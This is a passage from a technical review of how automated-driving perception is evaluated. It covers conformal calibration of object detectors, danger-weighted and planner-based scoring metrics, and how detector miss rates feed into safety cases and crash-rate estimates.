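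### Limiting misses, and dividing the allowance

Mukama (2024) presents a conformal method for bounding boxes and lists as a limitation that its guarantees apply only to detected objects. To limit missed detections, the developer also has to calibrate the confidence threshold.

A generalisation called conformal risk control does this with any loss between 0 and 1 that never rises as the output grows. Here the loss is the share of an image's objects that the detector misses, and lowering the threshold makes the output grow. The developer picks the highest threshold that satisfies

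(total loss over the n calibration images + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

The added 1 is the loss from the next image if it is a complete failure. With 99 images and a 5% target, the total loss may be at most 4. If the total loss is 9.2 at a threshold of 0.5, 5.1 at 0.3 and 3.8 at 0.2, only the threshold of 0.2 meets the target.

When the detection, class and box must all be correct, the developer divides the total error allowance among them. A 10% allowance could be split into 2% for misses, 4% for classes and 4% for boxes, with 1% for each of the box's four edges. With 99 calibration objects for each part, the class threshold is the score with rank 96, and the margin for each edge is its largest error in the calibration data. The developer has to fix the split before looking at the calibration data, because choosing the most convenient split afterwards would invalidate the guarantee.

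The parts also affect each other. Changing the threshold changes which boxes remain, and therefore the errors that the margins have to cover. Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, solve this without a second calibration set. They calculate two thresholds from the same images. One treats the next image as a complete failure, as above, and the detector uses this threshold in operation. The other treats the next image as free of errors. It is slightly higher, so it keeps fewer boxes, and the method uses it only to calibrate the margins and class sets. Margins that are large enough with fewer boxes are also large enough in operation. (The proof requires that extra boxes never increase the loss. This is not always true in practice, so the method replaces the loss with a slightly higher one for which it is.)

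In *Statistical Guarantees for Safe 2D Object Detection Post-processing*, Seferis, Burton and colleagues (2023) had already extended conformal calibration from box positions to classes, missed objects and detection in video. They also examined how the method behaves as the allowed error rates approach the levels that safety requires.

### How large the boxes and sets become

Andéol and colleagues tested their method on COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs with 80 object classes. They used 2,500 images for calibration and 2,500 for testing, and allowed a loss of up to 5% for boxes and 5% for classes. In the main comparisons, the measured joint loss was between 8% and 10%, within the guaranteed limit of 10%.

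The price depended on how the method pairs true objects with predicted boxes, which it has to do before it can measure any error. These are the best results for one detector, DETR:

| Pairing of objects and boxes | Enlargement of box sides | Classes per object |
|---|---|---|
| By position | 1.06 times | 44.3 |
| By class | 15.2 times | 1.04 |
| By a mixture of both | 1.40 times | 8.7 |

Pairing by position gives tight boxes, but an object's nearest box may have the wrong class, so the class sets must include more than half of all classes. Pairing by class gives smaller class sets but looser boxes. Even the mixture leaves the planner with almost nine possible classes for each object. Doubling the total error allowance to 20% reduced the mixture's sets to about one class and its box enlargement to 4%, but one image in five might then contain an error.

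The enlargement of 1.06 also comes from a weak requirement, that the boxes cover 95% of the objects' area on average. When 95% of the objects had to be entirely inside their boxes, the sides grew by a factor of 1.58. Andéol and colleagues consider the weaker requirement sensible in general but accept that some critical uses need the whole object covered, such as finding runways during landing (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025). Detecting a pedestrian beside a car's path is surely another, since the uncovered 5% could be the arm and leg nearest the car.

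The limit on misses was even weaker. In the reported tests, it required only that the detector keep about as many boxes as there are objects, wherever those boxes are, so a litter bin reported as a person could make up for a missed child. The box requirement partly fixes this by pairing every true object with a remaining box. A missed child then counts as uncovered unless an enlarged box happens to contain her.

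The method does not limit false alarms. With the strictest count, DETR kept 26 boxes per image, although COCO images have about seven annotated objects on average. Risk control needs a loss that never rises as the output grows, but an extra box can raise or lower the share of false alarms. A developer therefore has to measure false alarms separately.

### Margins that follow the difficulty of the object

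A fixed margin is too wide for a clearly visible car and often too narrow for a half-hidden one. Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, therefore trained a detector that also estimates the uncertainty of each box edge. They divided each calibration error by its estimated uncertainty, took the usual quantile of the results, and multiplied that quantile by the estimated uncertainty of each new edge to get its margin. The coverage guarantee holds even if the uncertainty estimates are poor, but the margins then fit the objects less well.

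The experiments used three sets of road images, KITTI, BDD and CODA, with between 1,589 and 37,189 predictions each. Each of 100 random splits used 80% of the predictions for calibration and 20% for testing. The allowed failure rate of 10% applied to each of a box's four edges, so the guarantee for a whole box was only 60%, rather than 90%. With one margin for all classes, the enlarged boxes contained between 69% and 75% of the objects.

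At this setting, margins scaled by uncertainty covered 2 to 3 percentage points fewer objects than fixed margins but fitted the objects more closely. On KITTI, the average IoU between the enlarged and true boxes was 80% with scaled margins and 75% with fixed ones.

The team also calibrated classes and boxes together, using a two-step method from *Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction*. The software first builds a class set, then uses the largest margin that any class in the set requires. An object with the wrong most probable class still gets a large enough margin if its true class is in the set. On KITTI, with a 99% target for the class, the sets contained the true class 99.85% of the time and had 1.8 classes on average. The detector was already right about the class more than 99% of the time, so this was an easy test. The boxes grew as the target rose:

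| Allowed failures per edge | Guarantee for the whole box | Boxes that contained the object | IoU, fixed margins | IoU, scaled margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 76–77% | 68% | 77% |
| 5% | 80% | 88% | 59% | 70% |

If an enlarged box contains the whole object, an IoU of 0.59 means its area is 1.7 times that of the object's true box, and an IoU of 0.70 means it is 1.4 times. Guaranteeing 90% coverage for whole boxes would require an error allowance of 2.5% per edge, which would make the boxes even larger.

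### A guarantee for a robot's whole path

A moving robot views the same obstacle from many positions, and a detection failure at just one of them can cause a collision. If a detector fails in 5% of views and the failures are independent, the probability of at least one failure in 20 views is 64%. Changing the planner may also change the detector's errors, because the robot then views obstacles from different positions.

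In *Perceive With Confidence*, Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) avoid both problems by calibrating over whole rooms. They created 400 simulated rooms, each 8 m by 8 m with one to five chairs, and ran a pre-trained detector from 2,000 positions in each. A room's score is the smallest margin by which the detector's boxes must be enlarged to cover every visible chair from all of these positions. The conformal margin is a quantile of the 400 room scores. Because each score accounts for the worst position in its room, the margin is valid for any path that any planner chooses through those positions.

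The team wanted at least 85% of new rooms to be free of errors. To guard against an unusually easy calibration set, they chose a stricter rank, so that the guarantee holds with 99% confidence. By their formula, the margin has to cover about 89% of the calibration rooms, which required 0.75 m on every side of every box. Calibrating to the average view instead gave a margin of 5 cm.

A robot that kept 75 cm clear of every box would often get stuck. But if the enlarged boxes cover the chairs from every position, the chairs must lie in the area where the boxes from all views overlap. The robot can therefore treat everything outside that overlap as free, and the blocked area shrinks with each new view. A guarantee for each view separately would not be enough, because a single bad view could remove a real chair from the map.

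In 100 new simulated rooms, the room-level method had no collisions and never marked part of a chair as free space. The version calibrated to the average view made that mistake in 54 rooms and collided in 14. After the team changed one weight in the planner, the average-view version made the mistake in 64 rooms, but its collisions fell to two. With the same change, the room-level method made the mistake in two rooms and still had no collisions.

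The team also tested a four-legged robot in 30 real room layouts with chairs that were not in the calibration data. The robot avoided collisions in 90% of trials with the room-level margin, but hit a chair in half of them with the average-view margin. The 90% result is consistent with the 85% target, but 30 trials are too few to confirm it. A robot that was safe in only 80% of rooms would have a 12% chance of doing at least as well.

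The guarantee assumes stationary obstacles and covers only those in view, so the planner must handle hidden ones. The robot moved at no more than 0.8 m/s. For a car, the nearest equivalent of a room would be a whole encounter with another road user, scored by its worst frame. That frame would depend on how the road user moved, and possibly on how they reacted to the car, so the developer could not just check a fixed set of positions.

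### What the percentage counts

A 90% guarantee can refer to objects, images or whole environments. In a set of 100 images, 90 might show one pedestrian each and the other ten might show ten each. A detector that finds everyone in the first 90 images and no one in the other ten has an average loss of 10% per image, but misses 100 of the 190 people. Andéol and colleagues calibrate per image because calibrating per object would assume that objects in the same image are independent. That reason is statistically sound, but assessing a car that drives through crowds also requires the miss rate per person.

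Averages can also hide differences between conditions. If a detector's boxes cover 98% of pedestrians by day and 58% at night, and a fifth of the calibration data was collected at night, overall coverage is 90%. A fleet that operates only at night would get 58% coverage. Developers can calibrate day and night separately, but Andéol and colleagues note that a guarantee for each individual image is impossible without further assumptions.

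The assumption that future data resemble the calibration data also fails if the weather, the cameras or the streets change after calibration. Ries and colleagues used CODA both to calibrate and to test a detector trained on BDD. Their results show that conformal prediction works with a detector in unfamiliar surroundings if the developer recalibrates it there, but they do not show what happens without recalibration, when the guarantee no longer applies.

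Neighbouring frames are not independent. Suppose a developer records 100 pedestrians for 100 frames each. If the detector misplaces the box of a man with a large rucksack in one frame, it will probably do so in the next, so his 100 frames are closer to one case than to 100. If each person counts once, the strictest target these data support is 99%, whereas 10,000 independent frames would be enough for 99.9%. To count each person once, the developer can take one random frame per person or give each person a single score for the whole appearance. For the same reason, a random split that puts frames from one drive into both the calibration and test data will make a detector look more dependable than it would be on a new drive.

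### High coverage and late detection

Suppose every object is in view for 20 frames. Births then make up 5% of all object-frames (frames counted once for each object in them). A detector that misses every object in its birth frame but finds it in the other 19 has a coverage of exactly 95%, which meets a 95% target.

One missed frame would not matter much for the child who runs out 25 m ahead of the car, because her frame limit is five. But coverage is also 95% if objects are in view for 100 frames and the detector misses the first five. If an object must be detected twice in a row to be confirmed, the planner would then learn of the child six frames after she comes into view, and the car would hit her at 15 km/h.

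In general, if a share b of the object-frames belongs to the period just after birth and overall coverage is C, coverage in that period can be as low as

1 − (1 − C)/b

or zero if this is negative. For b = 5%, an overall coverage of 99% guarantees only 80% at birth, and a guarantee of 99% at birth would take 99.95% overall. Long-lasting objects make this worse. A parked car that stays in view for a minute contributes 600 easy frames and one birth.

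Calibrating only on detected objects leaves out the frames before the first detection, so 95% coverage is compatible with any detection delay.

### Calibrating on new objects alone

To get a statistical guarantee that new objects are detected in time, the developer can treat each object as one case. For each object in the calibration data, the developer records the highest confidence of any correct detection from the birth frame up to the frame limit. With 999 objects and a 99% target, the 990th highest of these values becomes the confidence threshold. The detector will then find at least 99% of new objects in time, on average, provided they resemble the calibration objects. If confirmation requires two detections in a row, the developer takes the lower confidence in each pair of consecutive frames and records the highest of these instead.

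Detectors tend to be less confident about new objects, as in Cheong and colleagues' lidar tracker, so the resulting threshold will usually be lower than one calibrated on all frames. The developer can limit the extra false alarms by applying the lower threshold only to detections that match no existing track, but still has to count those that remain.

If the detector reports nothing for 2% of new objects within the frame limit, because some are persistently hard to detect, no threshold can achieve 99% detection within that limit. Driving more slowly can help by raising the frame limit.

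The guarantee also needs many births in the calibration set. The next table gives the smallest number that makes the target possible, and the number needed for 99% confidence that the result isn't due to a lucky calibration set. Both numbers assume that the object with the lowest confidence score sets the threshold.

| New objects detected in time | Fewest births | Births for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
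| 90% | 9 | 44 |
| 99% | 99 | 459 |
| 99.9% | 999 | 4,603 |
| 99.99% | 9,999 | 46,050 |

With so few births, one annotation mistake could determine the threshold, so a developer would want more. Ries and colleagues cite advice to use about 1,000 calibration cases per class for stable results, though some of their own classes had fewer. Each further subdivision, such as children at night in the rain, needs its own calibration cases. Annotators also have to mark the frame in which each object becomes visible.

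The most important births are rare. If a test fleet met one child running out between parked cars every 10,000 km, collecting 4,603 cases would take 46 million km. Staged tests with dummies and simulation can supply cases much faster, but the guarantee then applies only to dummies or simulated children. Dixit and colleagues' margin carried over from simulated chairs to real ones, at least in 30 rooms. For children, a developer would have to show that simulated ones are no easier to detect than real ones, which still requires recordings of real children.

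## Scoring perception by its effect on driving

Because average precision gives every missed object the same weight, researchers have tried two ways of making a score reflect the consequences of an error. One weights each object by the danger it poses. The other runs a planner on both the perceived and the true objects and compares the results.

### Weighting each object by its danger

Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2023), in *Evaluating Object (Mis)Detection From a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, calculate an object's weight from its position and its velocity relative to the car. They use its present distance d, the smallest distance r at which it will pass the car if neither changes velocity, and the time t until then. Each quantity gives a score that falls from 1 to 0 as the quantity rises to a chosen maximum. For distance, with a maximum of D, the score is

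κ_d = max(0, 1 − (d/D)²)

The scores κ_r and κ_t have the same form, with maximums R and T, but are zero if the object and the car are moving apart. The object's criticality is

κ = 1 − (1 − κ_d)(1 − κ_r)(1 − κ_t)

so a single high score is enough to make it critical. Safety-weighted recall is the share of all criticality that the detector finds:

R_S = (sum of κ′ over detected objects)/(sum of κ over all true objects)

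where κ′ is the criticality calculated from the detector's own estimates of position and velocity. A similar formula weights precision, and the two together give a critical average precision.

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h. A pedestrian is standing in its lane 15 m ahead, and three parked cars are 16, 22 and 28 m behind it. With D = R = 20 m and T = 8 s, one of the settings Ceccarelli and Montecchi tested, the pedestrian has a criticality of 1 because the car is heading straight for her. The nearest parked car has 0.36 and the other two have zero. If the detector places everything it finds correctly, the scores are:

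| Missed objects | Ordinary recall | Safety-weighted recall |
|---|---|---|
| The pedestrian | 0.75 | 0.26 |
| The three parked cars | 0.25 | 0.74 |

If the parked cars are instead the same distances ahead, with their centres 3 m to the side of the car's path, the car will pass them soon and closely. Each then has a criticality above 0.99, and weighted recall returns to 0.75 and 0.25. Even with the smallest maximums tested (5 m, 5 m and 2 s), the three cars together count more than twice as much as the pedestrian. The model gives less weight to objects the car has left behind, but it gives a car parked beside the lane almost as much weight as a person in the lane.

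Ceccarelli and Montecchi compared nine detectors on nuScenes, using only cars and 1,500 combinations of D, R and T. REG1.6 had the highest average precision, but SSNREG ranked first under some combinations. The difference was negligible in one example, where critical average precision was 0.7903 for SSNREG and 0.7895 for REG1.6. When a detection could be up to 4 m from the object's true centre, 1,425 of the 1,500 combinations changed the ranking in some way. Ceccarelli and Montecchi advise choosing the combination to suit the application. A developer should do this before seeing any results, because afterwards they could easily pick a flattering one.

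### Adding detection time and injuries

This criticality is the same for a lorry and a child in the same place. The metric in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025; first presented in 2020) also depends on whom the car would hit and how hard. Its three parts are quality, relevance and time.

The quality of detection is

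S_D = (MODA + MODP)/2

MODA is MOTA without the penalty for identity switches. MODP is the average IoU of the matched boxes. The metric reduces this average for nearby objects whose boxes fit poorly. S_T is a similar score for tracking.

To judge which road users are relevant, the software predicts where each one will be over slightly more than the car's braking time. A missed object is critical if it would come closer than the safe distance calculated from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a published set of rules. The object's type and the estimated impact speed then determine a factor f_c, which is 0.9 if a collision would do almost no harm, 0.75 if it would risk minor injuries, 0.5 if it would risk serious ones, and 0 if death is likely. If a frame contains several critical misses, f_c takes the value for the worst one.

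For time, the software measures the delay between an object becoming critical and its detection. A factor f_t falls from 1 to 0 as the average delay rises from 0.1 s to the car's full braking time, with above-average delays counted twice. In outline, the safety score is

S = f_c · f_t · (w_D·S_D + w_T·S_T)

where the weights w_D and w_T add up to 1.

Volk and colleagues increased the speeds in one KITTI scene to create a collision course. In that scene, a detector found five of nine objects (56% recall) and raised no false alarms (100% precision), but its safety score was 0 because it missed a cyclist in danger. Across all the KITTI recordings, Faster R-CNN had a higher mAP than YOLOv3 (0.64 against 0.51) but a slightly lower safety score (0.46 against 0.48). Volk and colleagues infer that Faster R-CNN missed or misplaced objects that the car might have collided with.

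### Scoring objects and lanes together

A missed car in the next lane is more dangerous if the software has also misjudged the edge of its own lane. Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, therefore score object detection and lane detection together. They drop Volk's tracking score and time factor, arguing that these largely repeat what the other parts measure.

An object's criticality c depends mainly on the time to collision, TTC, in seconds:

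c = 1/(1 + e^(3·(TTC − 2.5)))

This is about 0.99 at one second and 0.01 at four. Similar formulas cover near misses and vehicles approaching from behind, and the highest value counts. Any pedestrian the car could meet within about four seconds' walk gets a criticality of 1. The weight w of a missed object is its criticality times a severity between 0 and 1, which comes from accident statistics. The object score is

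S_obj = 1 − (16w₀ + 4w₁ + w₂ + …)/(16c₀ + 4c₁ + c₂ + …)

where the most dangerous object comes first, so that many harmless detections cannot hide one serious miss. (The paper sorts the weights in increasing order, which would do the opposite and is probably a slip.)

The lane score, S_lane, reflects how far ahead the software detects the lane, how far off it is sideways, and whether the error would lead into oncoming traffic. The combined score is

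S = 1 − (((1 − S_obj)⁵ + (1 − S_lane)⁵)/2)^(1/5)

The fifth power makes the combined score depend mostly on the worse of the object and lane scores. For example, an object score of 0.2 gives a combined score of only 0.30 even with perfect lane detection. A final step adjusts the result, such as by lowering it if a missed object is inside a wrongly detected lane.

The tests of EPSM used 159 simulated crashes from the DeepAccident dataset, with statistical models in place of real detectors, so the results do not rank any actual products. In one scene, the simulated detector keeps missing a car that approaches from the left. The object score falls from 0.74 to 0.04 over 28 frames, while F1, which combines precision and recall, stays between 0.76 and 0.93.

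The verbal ratings attached to these scores are less convincing. For a nine-year-old hit at 50 km/h, EPSM's injury formula gives a 63% probability of serious injury. If she is the only object, has a criticality of 1 and goes undetected while lane detection is perfect, the score is 0.56. That score is rated "bad, low probability of minor injuries" on EPSM's scale and "good" on Volk's older one. If the pedestrian were 80, the score would fall to 0.35, because older people are more easily injured. The formula is probably right about this difference in injury risk, but few developers would want a detector that gives children less priority than older people.

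### Comparing two plans

*Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (Philion, Kar and Fidler, 2020) uses a planner to weight perception errors. The planner is a neural network trained on 1.2 million vehicle trajectories from nuScenes. Its inputs are a map of crossings, pavements and car parks, and objects' bounding boxes from the last two seconds. It divides the area around the car into 30 cm cells and estimates the probability that the car will be in each cell at 16 moments over the next four seconds.

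The team runs the network once with the true objects, which gives probabilities p, and once with the detected ones, which gives q. The planning KL-divergence (PKL) is

PKL = sum over all moments and cells of p·ln(p/q)

PKL is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical. Suppose there is one moment and the car can only stop or continue. Given the true objects, the planner assigns stopping a probability of 90%. If missing a pedestrian reduces that probability to 10%, PKL is 0.9·ln 9 − 0.1·ln 9, or 1.76. If missing a car parked behind the vehicle reduces it only to 88%, PKL is 0.002.

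Philion and colleagues also took 75 scenes where PKL and the nuScenes detection score ranked two sets of detection errors differently, and asked people which set was more dangerous. In 79% of 730 responses, people chose the set that PKL ranked as worse, although some comments suggested that they had not fully understood the task.

PKL can produce a very different ranking from average precision. Ceccarelli and Montecchi, in *Better and safer autonomous driving with predicted object relevance*, compared six detectors on ten nuScenes scenes, including these four:

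| Detector | Sensor | mAP | Critical mAP | Mean PKL (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSN | lidar | 0.46 | 0.54 | 3.5 |
| REG | lidar | 0.45 | 0.53 | 79.0 |
| PGD | camera | 0.35 | 0.40 | 4.8 |
| FCOS3D | camera | 0.32 | 0.41 | 4.1 |

REG is almost the best detector by the first two measures and the worst by PKL. *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (Guo, Caesar and colleagues, 2020) cites a mean PKL of about 55 for a detector that reports no objects. A result worse than that suggests many phantom objects or a systematic fault, such as an orientation format that doesn't match the planner's. The usual explanation for REG's poor PKL, that the metric also depends on the size, orientation and velocity of the boxes, may therefore be incomplete.

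Guo and colleagues calculated PKL for every entry in the nuScenes detection challenge. PKL and mAP ranked the detectors similarly overall (a rank correlation of 0.93), but much less so among detectors with an mAP above 0.45 (0.47). They also found that PKL can improve when detection gets worse. At night, the mAP of a detector called Noah fell from 0.65 to 0.39, but its median PKL improved from 0.65 to 0.25, perhaps because the planner has less to react to on quiet streets.

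PKL also does not measure whether a change of plan is dangerous or safe. In the example with two options, braking needlessly for a phantom gives the same PKL, 1.76, as failing to brake for a pedestrian. Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2024), in *Object criticality for safer navigation*, ran into this problem when they kept every detection close to the car, however low its confidence. In one scene, this restored a nearby bus that the confidence threshold had removed. But it also added more phantoms, so REG's mean PKL rose from 79.0 to 81.4.

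### Building the planner's needs into the matching rule

*Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* takes planning into account without running a planner for each score. Its planning-aware average precision (P-AP) is ordinary average precision with a different matching rule. It leaves out hidden objects, which often have little effect on the plan, and accepts a detection only if

d_pred − d_true ≤ 0.5 m and (c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + c₄)/4 ≤ L

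The first condition compares the predicted and true distances to the object's nearest surface, so the predicted box may be nearer than the object but not much farther away. The half-metre stands for the margin a planner would keep. In the second condition, c₁ to c₄ are the position errors of the box's four corners, and L ranges from 0.5 to 2 m.

On nuScenes, BEVFusion, which combines camera and lidar, had an mAP of 68.4, well above the 56.3 of CenterPoint, which uses lidar alone. But CenterPoint had a higher planning-aware average (P-mAP), 36.9 compared with 26.0 for BEVFusion.

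The researchers then checked P-mAP against simulated driving on nuPlan, a planning benchmark, by shifting the true boxes before passing them to a planner:

| Shift | mAP | P-mAP | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 0.928 |
| 0.6 m nearer, objects within 20 m | 83.2 | 76.6 | 0.935 |
| 0.6 m farther, objects within 20 m | 83.3 | 24.7 | 0.858 |
| 0.6 m farther, objects beyond 20 m | 77.3 | 25.0 | 0.925 |

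For nearby objects, P-mAP falls sharply when the error is in the dangerous direction, while mAP does not distinguish that direction at all. But P-mAP falls just as sharply for distant objects, where the error hardly affects the driving.

### Whose planner, and which model of danger?

A score based on one planner may not apply to another. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) connected the same detectors to two planners. When given the true objects instead of detections, one planner completed 89.7% of the test drives successfully and the other 56.8%. A method for adapting detectors to new vehicles helped the first planner with all three detectors tested, but the second with only two.

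The best score also depends on what one wants to predict. *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (2026) found that a risk-weighted score did best for braking decisions, PKL for changes in the planner's own output, and TIP for plans judged against the recorded path. TIP, introduced in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023), measures how perception errors change the costs the planner assigns to possible paths. It can therefore register a phantom object close to the car even if the chosen path barely changes.

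Scoring perception in a way that depends on the planner can be defended, because the harm from an error also depends on the planner, as it did in Tempe. A developer can test with the planner that will drive the car and repeat the test whenever that planner changes. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* instead estimates how much effort it would take to avoid a collision after each perception error, which requires no complete driving system. This estimate doesn't depend on a planner, but it still relies on assumptions about how cars and people move.

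The best way to choose between scores is to run the detectors in a driving system and compare each score with how well the car drives. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz and colleagues, 2023) did this with 16 lidar detectors in the CARLA simulator. Average precision had a correlation of 0.90 with the number of collisions, and the nuScenes detection score 0.91. Two planner-based scores, which measured how far detection errors moved the planned path, reached only 0.77 and 0.65, even though they used the same planner that drove the car. This may be because, like PKL, they penalise a metre's change in the path equally whether it makes the car needlessly cautious or puts it in danger. Average precision with more weight on nearby objects had the highest correlation, 0.955.

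Schreier and colleagues used only one planner and did not test PKL itself. Still, their result favours simple danger weights, as do the closed-loop tests by Liao and colleagues, in which a score for covering the near side of objects helped predict collisions. Planner comparisons have not yet shown a similar advantage in driving tests.

### How a single score can hide a late detection

Adding different properties together lets a gain in one offset a loss in another. Suppose ten objects are each in view for 100 frames, and the detector misses the child from the running example for the first eight frames she is in view, so the car hits her at 27 km/h. Those eight misses lower MODA by 0.8 percentage points. If the average IoU of the other boxes rises from 0.80 to 0.81, MODP rises by 1 percentage point, so S_D goes up.

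Volk's metric multiplies this score by f_c and f_t to prevent such trade-offs, but these factors don't fully prevent them. If the detector finds an object before it becomes critical, the delay counts as negative. Suppose nine cars are detected one second early and the child 0.8 s late. Even with her delay counted twice, the average is below zero, so f_t stays at 1. f_c does penalise the frames in which she is missed, but if the score is averaged over a 20-second recording at ten frames a second, those eight frames can lower it by at most 4%.

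The other scores don't account for how many frames a detector needs to detect an object. The latency-aware average precision in *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* includes time, and it ranks the faster TransFusion-L above BEVFusion, although BEVFusion has the higher mAP. However, it measures only computing time, so a fast detector that repeatedly misses a new object is penalised only slightly. A developer can avoid this problem by first requiring detection within each object's frame limit, then using a weighted score to choose among the detectors that pass.

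None of these scores bounds risk. A score of 0.8 is not a probability, and Volk et al. and Gamerdinger et al. both state that their metrics cannot guarantee a vehicle's safety. Conformal risk control could add a statistical limit. If safety-weighted recall used the true criticality throughout, 1 minus that recall would never rise as the detector kept more boxes. A developer could then calibrate a confidence threshold to limit the average of that quantity, but this would not limit the risk in any one scene.

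An alternative is to use ordinary perception measures and set the pass mark according to safety needs. Hoss and colleagues describe this approach, and the safety specification ISO/PAS 21448 also suggests it. The frame limit is a pass mark of this kind.

### Object scores for end-to-end systems

Scoring an object list seems pointless if an end-to-end network can turn sensor data into a driving path without producing one. A higher object-detection score also does not always mean safer driving. For example, Liao and colleagues' safer version of SparseDrive had a lower general detection score than the original.

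Some recent end-to-end work still uses object measures. *AutoDrive-P3* (2026) trains a driving model with a separate reward for detecting key objects, calculated partly from IoU and F1, and argues that accurate perception is necessary but not sufficient for good planning. *DriveMamba* (2026) reports mAP and the nuScenes detection score alongside path errors and collisions. These choices show that researchers find object measures useful, but they don't show that a system without them would be unsafe.

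The stronger argument for keeping object scores is that the easiest replacement, comparing the planned path with a human driver's recorded one, works poorly. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, found in simulation that such offline errors predict actual driving even less well than earlier studies had suggested. A measure based on the model's own uncertainty improved the correlation by over 13%, but this result also came from simulation. Collision figures can also be faulty. *DriveMamba* corrects an earlier method that did not properly account for the car's changing heading.

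Driving tests avoid these problems, but they rarely capture events such as a child running out in front of the car. An object-level test can use every recorded pedestrian who comes into view, including those who never step into the road, so it collects evidence about late detection much faster.

That evidence counts only if the planned path depends on the objects the network reports. A network with a separate detection output might report a child without braking for her, or brake for a child missing from its object list. A developer can measure such a system's reaction directly by counting the frames from the child's first appearance in the ground truth until the planned path begins to slow the car for her. This measurement does not need the network's object list, and the stopping distance still determines how many frames are allowed.

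## Combining the guarantees in one safety argument

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For an automated car, the main claim is about crashes, but detector tests measure miss rates and position errors. To connect the two, a developer has to show which perception errors lead to a crash and how often those errors occur.

### What published requirements cover

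In 2020, Gauerhof and colleagues worked out what a pedestrian detector must achieve if a car is to stop at crossings. According to Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, one of their requirements is that the detector place pedestrians within 50 cm of their actual position. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) adapts the list for SMIRK, an emergency-braking system that runs only in a simulator. SMIRK's radar looks for objects that the car would hit within four seconds, and a camera detector then decides whether each one is a pedestrian. These are the main requirements for the detector:

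| Requirement | Property covered |
|---|---|
| Misses at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 m | detection, but not its timing |
| In 99% of five-frame sequences, at ten frames a second, misses no pedestrian within 80 m more than once | timely detection, in part |
| Identifies pedestrians within 80 m with 93% accuracy | detection and class |
| Raises at most one false alarm per 1,000 images | none, but it caps false alarms |
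| Places pedestrians within 50 cm | localisation |

The list sets no requirement for tracking, since the radar supplies the tracks and speeds.

The five-frame rule is stricter than the 7% limit. If a detector misses 7% of pedestrians independently in each frame, about 4% of five-frame sequences contain more than one miss, four times what the rule allows. To comply, the detector needs a per-frame miss rate of at most about 3.3%.

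Even so, the rule doesn't guarantee timely detection, because the 1% of sequences that may fail can all come just after a pedestrian appears. Suppose each pedestrian is in the camera's view for the full four seconds, which gives 36 sequences of five frames. If the detector misses a pedestrian in the first six frames, which is too long a delay for the child in the running example, only five of those sequences fail. The detector could miss one pedestrian in 14 this way and still comply with the rule.

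SMIRK's hazard analysis also counts on a driver who can brake when the detector misses someone, so a driverless car would need stricter limits.

A safety requirement for each encounter is easier to connect to accidents than one for each frame. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) derives such a requirement for software that reads signs while an aircraft taxis. The detector and the confirmation rule together must have a probability below 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation of failing to confirm a certain type of sign. If the rule needs x detections in n frames, the sign goes unconfirmed when the detector misses it in at least n − x + 1 of them. With three detections required in five frames, for example, the detector would need a miss rate below about 2.7% per frame, provided the misses are independent.

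### What the standards ask for

ISO 26262, the established safety standard for car electronics, covers hazards caused by faults. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault, such as when a detector works as designed but does not recognise a person in a dark coat. Developers who follow it look for the conditions that trigger such failures, reduce the risk, and test for conditions they did not foresee. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI components in road vehicles. To follow it, developers derive the component's safety requirements from the vehicle's, show that the training and test data are suitable, and present the evidence in an assurance argument.

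UL 4600 requires a safety case for the whole autonomous product and provides checklists of what the case should address. The standard sets no target failure rates (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System for GoA 4*). None of these documents prescribes a frame limit for pedestrians, so a developer has to calculate one and justify it.

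### From missed frames to a crash rate

Salay and colleagues propose a template for this calculation, called ISCaP. The developer starts with a hazard, such as driving into a stopped car, and works out which sequences of perception errors would cause it. The crash rate from that hazard is then at most the product of three factors:

- how often the situation occurs
- the probability of a harmful sequence of errors in that situation
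- the probability that such a sequence ends in a crash

The developer adds up these products for all known hazards and includes an allowance for unknown ones.

In the worked example, an automated car using the lidar detector PointPillars approaches a stopped car at 40 km/h. It starts braking gently, at 2.0 m/s², from 34.7 m away, and would normally stop 4 m short. If the detector misses the stopped car nine times in a row, the tracker deletes the track, and in the worst case the planner accelerates because the road appears to be free.

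Missed detections are most dangerous when the automated car is 19.65 m from the stopped car and has slowed to about 29 km/h. If it then accelerates for 0.48 s, or about five frames at ten frames per second, its maximum braking of 2.86 m/s² is only just enough to avoid a crash. The tracker covers another nine frames, so a crash takes at least 14 misses.

The approach lasts at most 55 frames. If the detector misses the car with probability p in each frame, independently of the others, the probability of at least 14 misses is

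Σ C(55, k)·p^k·(1 − p)^(55 − k), summed from k = 14 to 55

where C(55, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames out of 55. Salay and colleagues measured p on KITTI, separately for crowded scenes, which have more than ten objects within 40 m:

| | Other scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Frames tested | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper bound on miss rate, 99% confidence | 6.7% | 11.0% |
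| Probability of at least 14 misses | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |
| Largest plausible share of scenes | 97.3% | 4.3% |

(The paper's printed definition of the measure counts frames without a hazardous miss, but the tables contain miss rates.)

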